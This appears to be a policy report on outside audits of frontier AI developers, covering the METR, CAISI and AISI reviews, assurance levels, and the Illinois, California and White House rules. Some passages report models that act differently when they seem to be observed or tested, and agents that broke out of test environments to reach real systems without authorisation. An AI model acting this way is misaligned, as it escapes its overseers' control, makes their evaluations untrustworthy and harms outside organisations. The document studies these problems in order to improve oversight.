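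All these details come from the companies, though NIST, CAISI's parent agency, agrees that CAISI's research led to concrete improvements. UK AISI refers readers to the companies' accounts. The agencies also benefit from appearing useful. Still, an attack that works before a repair and fails afterwards is much better evidence than a company's promise to do more. The companies also wanted to fix these faults, because they could harm customers and the repairs cost little compared with a delayed launch.

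The table brings the engagements together.

| Reviewer and subject | What the reviewer saw | What it advised or reported | What changed | Refused or unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on the Opus 4 sabotage report | Unredacted report, internal review, checklist, one interview | Clearer evidence, more tests, less pressure on written reasoning | Anthropic corrected its account of its training and revised the report | Three significant and nine minor issues |
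| METR on the Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to questions | Stricter tests, wider monitoring | Revisions that resolved eight issues | Weak evidence on abilities and on hidden misbehaviour |
| METR on the gpt-oss tests | Draft paper, data description, transcripts | 17 recommendations | Eight or nine adopted | Published criteria for a High rating |
| OpenAI and Anthropic on each other | Public models with some safeguards relaxed | Jailbreaks, refusals, help with misuse | No repair credited to the tests | No formal list of recommendations |
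| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent | Early access, then the released product | Two security faults | Both fixed within one business day | None reported |
| AISI on OpenAI's biological safeguards | Prototypes, less restricted models, monitors' reasoning | More than a dozen reports | Product fixes, better enforcement, retrained filters | No count of reports without a fix |
| CAISI and AISI on Anthropic's filters | Prototypes, unprotected models, internal documents | Several kinds of weakness | Patches and a redesign | None reported |

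### Auditing the organisation as well as the model

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, would make such engagements more like financial audits. The auditor would check the company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI.

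Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation because tests of a model can miss risks that come from how the company operates. Even if a chatbot refuses every dangerous request in a test, the company may run another copy for its own staff with fewer safeguards, store the weights where many employees can copy them, or let a sales manager overrule the safety team. The proposal therefore covers computing hardware and how a company makes decisions, including decisions about models it never releases.

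The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each of which removes some of the assumptions that the auditor makes at the level below.

| Level | What the auditor still assumes, or no longer needs to | Judgement in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and reaches conclusions mainly about a particular system | Best existing practice; recommended as the baseline for frontier AI |
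| AAL-2 | Relies less on the company's statements, sees more confidential material and takes a broader view of the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted, across the company's relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | No longer assumes the company is honest, because the auditor can rule out any deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

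Anthropic's statement about its training shows how the levels might work in practice. An auditor who accepted the first answer, that the pressure was negligible, would be relying on the company's word. An auditor who examined the training records and questioned the staff would catch an honest mistake. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would also have to detect records the company had falsified. METR asked a follow-up question instead of simply accepting the first answer, but it depended on Anthropic to investigate and report what it found. METR also could not verify the company's estimates of how much computing power had gone into training.

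Even with published grades, a company could choose the lowest level it thinks customers will accept. Brundage and colleagues recommend research and trials to make AAL-3 and AAL-4 possible.

### When a finding expires

A developer can change a model, its instructions or its filters within days of an audit. Under the proposal, every finding would list the conditions it depends on and would lapse automatically when any of them no longer holds. For example, a finding that depends on a filter checking every request would expire on the day the company starts exempting some customers.

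METR's reviews already contain limits of this kind. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 listed conditions under which its conclusion would also cover later models. METR thought the list should also require that no other major AI developer uses Claude on a large scale with weaker safeguards. If a rival began to do so, the argument about sabotage at other companies would be much less convincing.

A newly published review may also not cover the developer's newest model. On 8 May 2026, METR published another review for Anthropic, this time on the risk that AI might automate AI research. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026) states that its conclusions cover Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not the newer Claude Mythos Preview. A reader who remembered only that METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk report might assume that the conclusions also applied to Mythos Preview.

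### Speed and the shortage of auditors

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. A review as long as METR's first one for Anthropic, started the day GPT-6 Astra launched, would have finished six days before GPT-6.2 Astra arrived. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (*Scientific American*, September 2026) that the models are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

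Brundage and colleagues reply that an auditor need not start over with each model. It could review what changes slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, at regular intervals. A new release or serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor smaller changes continuously. This would save work, but an auditor would still need a way to test new abilities before each launch.

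Qualified auditors are also scarce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team. One sign of the shortage is how often developers turn to METR, which lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in 2026, Anthropic said it planned to ask METR for an independent review of those incidents too.

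Brundage and colleagues suggest that small auditing firms could work together or hire specialists, and that an accreditation scheme could help the profession grow. They acknowledge that rapid growth could lower standards and reduce audits to ticking boxes. Automated checks would leave people more time for interviews and judgement, though someone would also have to audit the software.

### Models that recognise their examiners

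A model might answer differently when it is being audited. In August 2026, the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that leading models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be, even when the task is the same. With people who appeared to work at AI companies, the models tended to be more cautious and to reason at greater length, though the differences were small on average. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, while newer models' reasoning does not.

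In its reviews of Anthropic, METR noted that Opus 4.6 might have been able to tell that a scenario was artificial. METR considered this a significant weakness in the evidence and recommended studying how often the model recognises tests and what difference this makes. It also suggested reserving some tests that developers never use to improve a model, so that a good score is less likely to come from practice.

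Chiodo would sample the model's behaviour when it has no sign that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that this finds problems only after they have happened. Access to training records and staff partly avoids the difficulty, because that evidence does not depend on how the model behaves in a test. Such access helped METR find the mistake about training pressure. But records of what a developer did to a model cannot by themselves establish what the model learned. Steinhardt said the field does not really know how to solve the wider problem.

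### Dependence on goodwill

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators should work inside frontier companies, with the right to publish and access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also distrusted Anthropic's right to redact reports. Amodei says the company could remove secrets and legally privileged material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable.

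Evaluators do need close contact with a company's staff. Chiodo himself argues that access to people matters more than access to documents, because nobody can make sense of a million files without help. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. They would also give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, so that some of the people who could act on a finding would see it even if it were redacted from the public version.

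A company that grants evaluators access can also restrict it, sometimes for good reasons. In the summer of 2026, during cybersecurity tests by AISI and the security firm Irregular, several companies' models acted outside the limits of the exercise and reached real systems on the internet. AISI stopped its tests and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. OpenAI (2026) then announced a review of its terms for outside testing, including when to let evaluators lower safeguards or connect a model to the internet. Stricter terms could prevent accidents but could also make tests less realistic, and the developer decides how strict to be.

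Government testers depend on politicians as well as companies. In August 2026, the White House completed a voluntary framework for companies to give the government previews of powerful models, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. A month later the text was still secret, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported, so outsiders could not tell what the companies had agreed to.

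The American centre was meanwhile becoming less independent of the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would transfer there. By November, officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) added that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The centre may still find faults and get companies to fix them, but the public is now less likely to hear about it.

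Brundage and colleagues want to give companies commercial reasons to accept audits, so that audits depend less on goodwill. Governments could require an audit before buying an AI system. They could also require suppliers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks, which would give insurers a reason to ask for evidence of safety. A developer that did not need government contracts could still refuse an audit.

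## Laws and pledges that require outside audits, 2025 and 2026

In 2026, after California and New York had required frontier developers to publish safety documents, Illinois passed the first state law requiring outside audits. Companies have until 2028 to comply, so an American frontier developer can still refuse an audit at the end of 2026. California has since passed two laws about auditors, and six companies have promised the White House that they will each hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026.

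### Laws that require publication

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it measures and reduces catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk tests and disclose whether and how far outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require it to use any.

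New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The law firm Cooley notes that neither state requires an independent audit. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required one every year from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

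The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, must also test them for risks and put safeguards in place. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators test each of these models and to send the European Commission's AI Office a report on it. They can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

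| Law | Main documents | Outside examination | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, report with each new model | No audit required | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | No audit required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code | Technical documentation, safety framework, report to the AI Office | Independent tests under the code, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
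| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as California | Yearly audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The best-known alleged breach of SB 53 concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 and treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for any such model, and that the company had released this one without them. OpenAI, which wrote the framework and can revise it, denied breaking the law. It said that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Only California's attorney general can bring a case under SB 53.

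The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act since August 2026. In early December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research.

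### Who must have an audit in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the act is modelled substantially on the California and New York laws. According to DLA Piper (2026), the prominent difference is the audit, which Illinois is the first state to require for AI models.

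The law uses the same thresholds as California's. The 10²⁶ calculations include any later retraining, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by training a model in stages. A company with $400 million in revenue that trained such a model would have to publish a basic report on it, but wouldn't need a framework or an audit.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law requires large developers to register with the state and protect whistleblowers from 1 January 2027. The framework and audit requirements start on 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

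The framework deals only with catastrophic risk. Illinois defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. The definition would not cover a chatbot's contribution to 60 deaths in 60 separate incidents. It also does not cover unequal error rates in face analysis or hiring, the subject of most earlier AI audits.

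For each new model, the developer must publish the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments. Developers can publish this information in a model card or system card. The basic list resembles the first two sections of the 2018 model card, but the law doesn't require test results broken down by group.

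### What the auditor must judge

The audit covers one section of the law, which requires the developer to write, follow and publish a framework. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with that section. For any material deviation, the auditor explains what happened and why, and can recommend ways to improve compliance.

The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for safety have real authority. This could reveal problems that could not be found by testing a model. For example, a framework might put a safety director in charge of approving releases, but a sales executive might have overruled the director twice. An auditor who read the release records and interviewed both people would have to describe that.

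The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor has some reason to look at the evidence behind them. If a developer announced that its model could not help anyone make a biological weapon, but its own tests suggested otherwise, the auditor could report a deviation. The developer would have a defence if it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

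Another section of the law requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but the audit does not cover this requirement. The auditor may check that the developer has a process for dealing with incidents, because the framework must describe one. But nothing obliges the auditor to search the developer's records for unreported incidents, even though an outsider with access to those records would be well placed to find them.

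The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The law does not mention testing the model. An auditor could argue that some tests are necessary, for example to check that a safeguard in the framework is switched on, and a developer could reply that its own test records are enough.

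### What a compliance audit leaves unjudged

SB 315 requires each developer to describe how it sets danger thresholds and reduces risk. It doesn't say where the thresholds should be. Consider two developers whose models get the same score on a test of dangerous biological knowledge:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Promise in the framework | Delay any model that scores above 50% | Delay any model that scores above 90% |
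| Model's score | 70% | 70% |
| What the developer does | Adds strong filters and releases the model on schedule | Releases the model on schedule without filters |
| Auditor's finding | Material deviation | Compliance |

Developer A's product is probably safer than Developer B's, but only A has broken the law. A could face a penalty of up to $1 million because a developer's failure to follow its own framework is itself a violation. B's threshold may be far too high, and the test may be a poor measure of how much the model could help a terrorist. The auditor has no duty to comment on the threshold or the test.

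The easiest way for Developer A to get a clean report next year is to raise its threshold to 90%. It would have to publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days. A journalist could then point out the change, but the law doesn't require the state or the auditor to agree with the justification. Four leading developers have already weakened or dropped their promises to pause, and an Illinois auditor would check whether they follow the later versions.

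METR's reviews for Anthropic went further than an Illinois audit has to, because METR judged whether the evidence supported the company's conclusion that the risk was low. An Illinois auditor can give a clean report without judging that. However, the Illinois audit is compulsory, while METR could review Anthropic only by invitation.

Legislators left the content of the frameworks to the companies because nobody has agreed on a score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, and a number written into law in 2026 could look absurd by 2028. A compliance audit makes it harder for a developer to publish an impressive framework and then ignore it. That is a real gain if companies are breaking their own rules, though audits achieve little when those rules are weak.

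### The auditor's independence

The developer chooses the auditor and pays for the work. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with specialists in the safety of frontier models, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. In American accounting, generally accepted auditing standards are detailed rules for checking financial statements. AI safety has no equivalent yet, so the first auditors will have much freedom to decide what a proper audit involves.

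These rules stop a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but not from hiring a more lenient auditor the following year. The law doesn't require developers to change auditors regularly. It also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could sell the developer consulting services as well. Illinois adopted none of the four reforms from the Gujarat experiment, which included random assignment and surprise re-checks.

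Audits under the Illinois law are more independent, by the tests Bogen proposed for the Center for Democracy & Technology, than reviews where the developer negotiates the scope, because the legislature has set the main questions. But the developer still makes the redactions, and the auditor may still want to be hired again the next year.

### Publication and penalties

The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. It may not remove a finding just because it is embarrassing, but a weakness in a safeguard is often also useful to an attacker, so developers will have a plausible case for hiding some of the worst findings.

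State officials won't automatically see more than the public does. The developer sends them the redacted report, and any access they request is also subject to redactions. The law exempts any unredacted report they hold from public-records requests, so they may be able to obtain a full copy in some other way, such as through an investigation.

The law sets a date for hiring the auditor but no deadline for finishing the audit. A developer could hire an auditor in early 2028 and not receive a report until the end of that year. At the pace of OpenAI's Astra launches in 2026, a company would release almost five flagship models between yearly audits.

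The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit, publishing false statements and failing to follow the framework. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $600 million. Only the attorney general can sue. The state can't stop a release because of a bad audit, but the attorney general could use the audit as evidence in a case.

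### California's rules for auditors

California approved two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a state designation for skilled auditors, and AB 1405 creates a compulsory register.

Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, methods and conflicts of interest, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A designated organisation can accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, but not one that depends on the result. Each year it must report its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. The agency must also write procedures for suspending organisations, for example over misleading audit reports or poor cybersecurity.

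No developer has to hire one of these organisations. An early version of the bill gave developers a strong reason to do so, according to the official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If somebody sued over an injury or property damage caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

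The early version would probably have led more developers to seek certification. It would also have made a lenient organisation's certificate as valuable in court as a strict one's, as long as both organisations kept their state designation. The final version avoids that problem but gives developers little reason to pay for an assessment unless customers or insurers ask for one.

AB 1405 is stricter. From 1 January 2029, the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars anyone not on the state's register from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit". A covered audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A voluntary audit of whether a developer follows SB 53 would seem to count, but a test of how well a model writes computer viruses probably wouldn't, and an audit under the Illinois law probably wouldn't either.

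To register, an auditor supplies contact details, any accreditations, a list of the California laws it audits under and a description of its procedures. Auditors don't have to pass an examination, and the state must announce prominently that registration is no endorsement. The more useful rules concern the work itself:

- **Interests:** An auditor cannot take a job if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee doesn't count as such a relationship.
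- **Own work:** An auditor cannot examine a system or control that it designed or operated for the client.
- **Staff:** Nobody may work on the audit if they had material responsibility for its subject as the client's employee in the previous 12 months. While the audit is under way, those working on it can't seek or accept a job with the client.
- **Reports:** The auditor must describe possible remedies for each deficiency, where appropriate, and any important gaps in the evidence or access it had.

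The last rule could help prevent audit-washing. Although ORCAA's audit of HireVue stated its limits, HireVue presented it as a broad endorsement. A compulsory statement of gaps would help a careful reader check such claims, but AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the client, which doesn't have to publish it.

The legislature also removed a rule in an earlier version that would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job with the client. The final law lets them start the day after they finish, so an auditor who hopes for such a job still has a reason to be lenient.

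Licensed accountants satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their profession's own standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Other auditors can lose their place on the register after a warning and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Accountants have long experience of checking records and managing conflicts of interest, but that experience doesn't teach them how to judge the quality of a biology test.

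Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" at a legislative hearing on an earlier draft. The Chamber's representative argued that there were no objective standards for judging the quality of an AI auditor, and that a register without them would breed distrust. The Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to financial audits and said businesses would not work without audited financial statements. The final law requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", a qualification that partly supports the Chamber's objection. SB 813's working groups are supposed to help identify standards. They must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts, so the audited industry will help decide what makes a good auditor.

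### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump met technology executives and released an agreement on AI safety. SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026) describes the standards as voluntary and quotes Trump calling the agreement "almost like a constitution, in a way".

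The accord commits each company to setting up an internal team to monitor safety, establishing technical controls, bringing in an outside auditor or evaluator, and having an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The controls are meant to keep AI systems from hacking into computer systems or entering them in other unintended ways, as several companies' models had done that summer.

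The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
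| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The last commitment is the weakest because it only requires a company to aim to hold the meeting. Stan points out that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. A company can therefore keep its promise by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December, and the public may not learn for a long time whether the auditor found anything. The article appeared on 6 December, 25 days before the deadline for hiring auditors.

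The order of the deadlines is also odd. An audit needs stated criteria, but the companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards for the controls. This could work well if the auditors use the month to criticise the drafts, but they would then find it harder to judge the finished standards impartially, having helped to write them.

According to The Straits Times, the auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. That is a sensible question about an agent that breaks out of a test, but it is less useful if the design itself is dangerous. For example, a model that is very good at finding flaws in other people's software is working as intended if its developer built it to do that.

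Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who can conduct an assessment, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could make the same promise and get assessments of very different rigour. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on the auditors' work. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so the company would gain from rules that favour accredited firms. But the gaps are real, and Illinois and California have written at least some rule on each.

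The pledge may change little at companies that already work with outsiders. Four of the six have worked with METR, and the accord accepts evaluators as well as auditors, so those four might meet the deadline by extending an existing arrangement. METR doesn't list SpaceX or Nvidia among its past partners. If either appointed an outside auditor or evaluator for the first time, that would be better evidence that the accord had an effect, especially if the appointee could see unreleased models.

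The White House has not announced any penalty for missing a deadline. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the government as saying that the companies "committed" to the January standards. A public promise can have some legal weight because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, but political pressure may matter more. The Straits Times reports that Trump was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, and that AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors in 2025 to a political committee aligned with him. Those donations give critics a reason to doubt how hard the administration would push the companies.

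### Federal proposals

Congress could replace this mixture of state laws and pledges with one national rule. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June 2026, groups independent verification with transparency and whistleblower protection. It has a separate section on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Anthropic circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. The Next Web reported that the bill would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a stronger plan with compulsory risk assessments,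 outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies and government power to block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

| Measure | Rules for the auditor or evaluator | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer hires one; no financial interest, no fee that depends on the result | A redacted report, and a penalty if the state proves a violation |
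| California AB 1405 | Registration and conflict rules from 2029 | The auditor suggests remedies to the client |
| White House accord | The developer hires one; independence undefined | The internal team responds and a board committee oversees it |
| Anthropic's bill | No licence needed | The government can ask a court to block the model, if catastrophe is imminent |
| Amodei's November plan | Evaluators work inside the company | The government can block risky training |

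The word "imminent" could limit when the government can act. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, and that the developer's filters stop 99% of such requests. The danger is serious, but a court might not call it imminent until somebody had got past the filters and started work. Under Amodei's plan, the government could act earlier, while the company was still training the model. It could also be wrong more often, because it would be judging an unfinished model.

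Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, though the company told The Next Web that this wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten. Illinois already allows its agency to accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's own rules, but only if the federal standard includes independent audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter. If Congress passed a weaker law that overrode the states, the Illinois audit requirement could end before anyone had carried out an audit.

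### The case over capture and cost

Developers have mostly preferred one set of rules to many. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, while OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code or a testing agreement with the federal government. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that California, New York and Illinois have now created a national standard in practice, because developers will operate the same models in those states and everywhere else. If so, the Illinois audit requirement will affect companies well outside the state.

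Opponents worry that the largest companies will protect themselves by helping to write requirements that they can already meet and newcomers cannot. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Illinois limits this risk by exempting companies with revenue of $500 million or less from the audit, but a small company with a dangerous model would also be exempt. Desai also points to the cost to smaller developers and suggests that expectations should match the risks.

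Auditors could also be captured by the companies that pay them. A handful of developers will buy almost all the Illinois audits, so losing one client could badly hurt a specialist firm. A large accounting firm could better afford to lose a developer's business, but it may want to sell tax advice or other services to that developer.

The law firm Cooley, which advises companies on such audits, says they can improve risk management and public confidence. It also warns that an audit report could guide regulators or become evidence in a lawsuit. It recommends that companies review the role of legal privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers confidential. A company that moved its frankest risk assessments into its legal department might then refuse to show them to the auditor, and the two sides would have to argue over whether those documents were "reasonably necessary".
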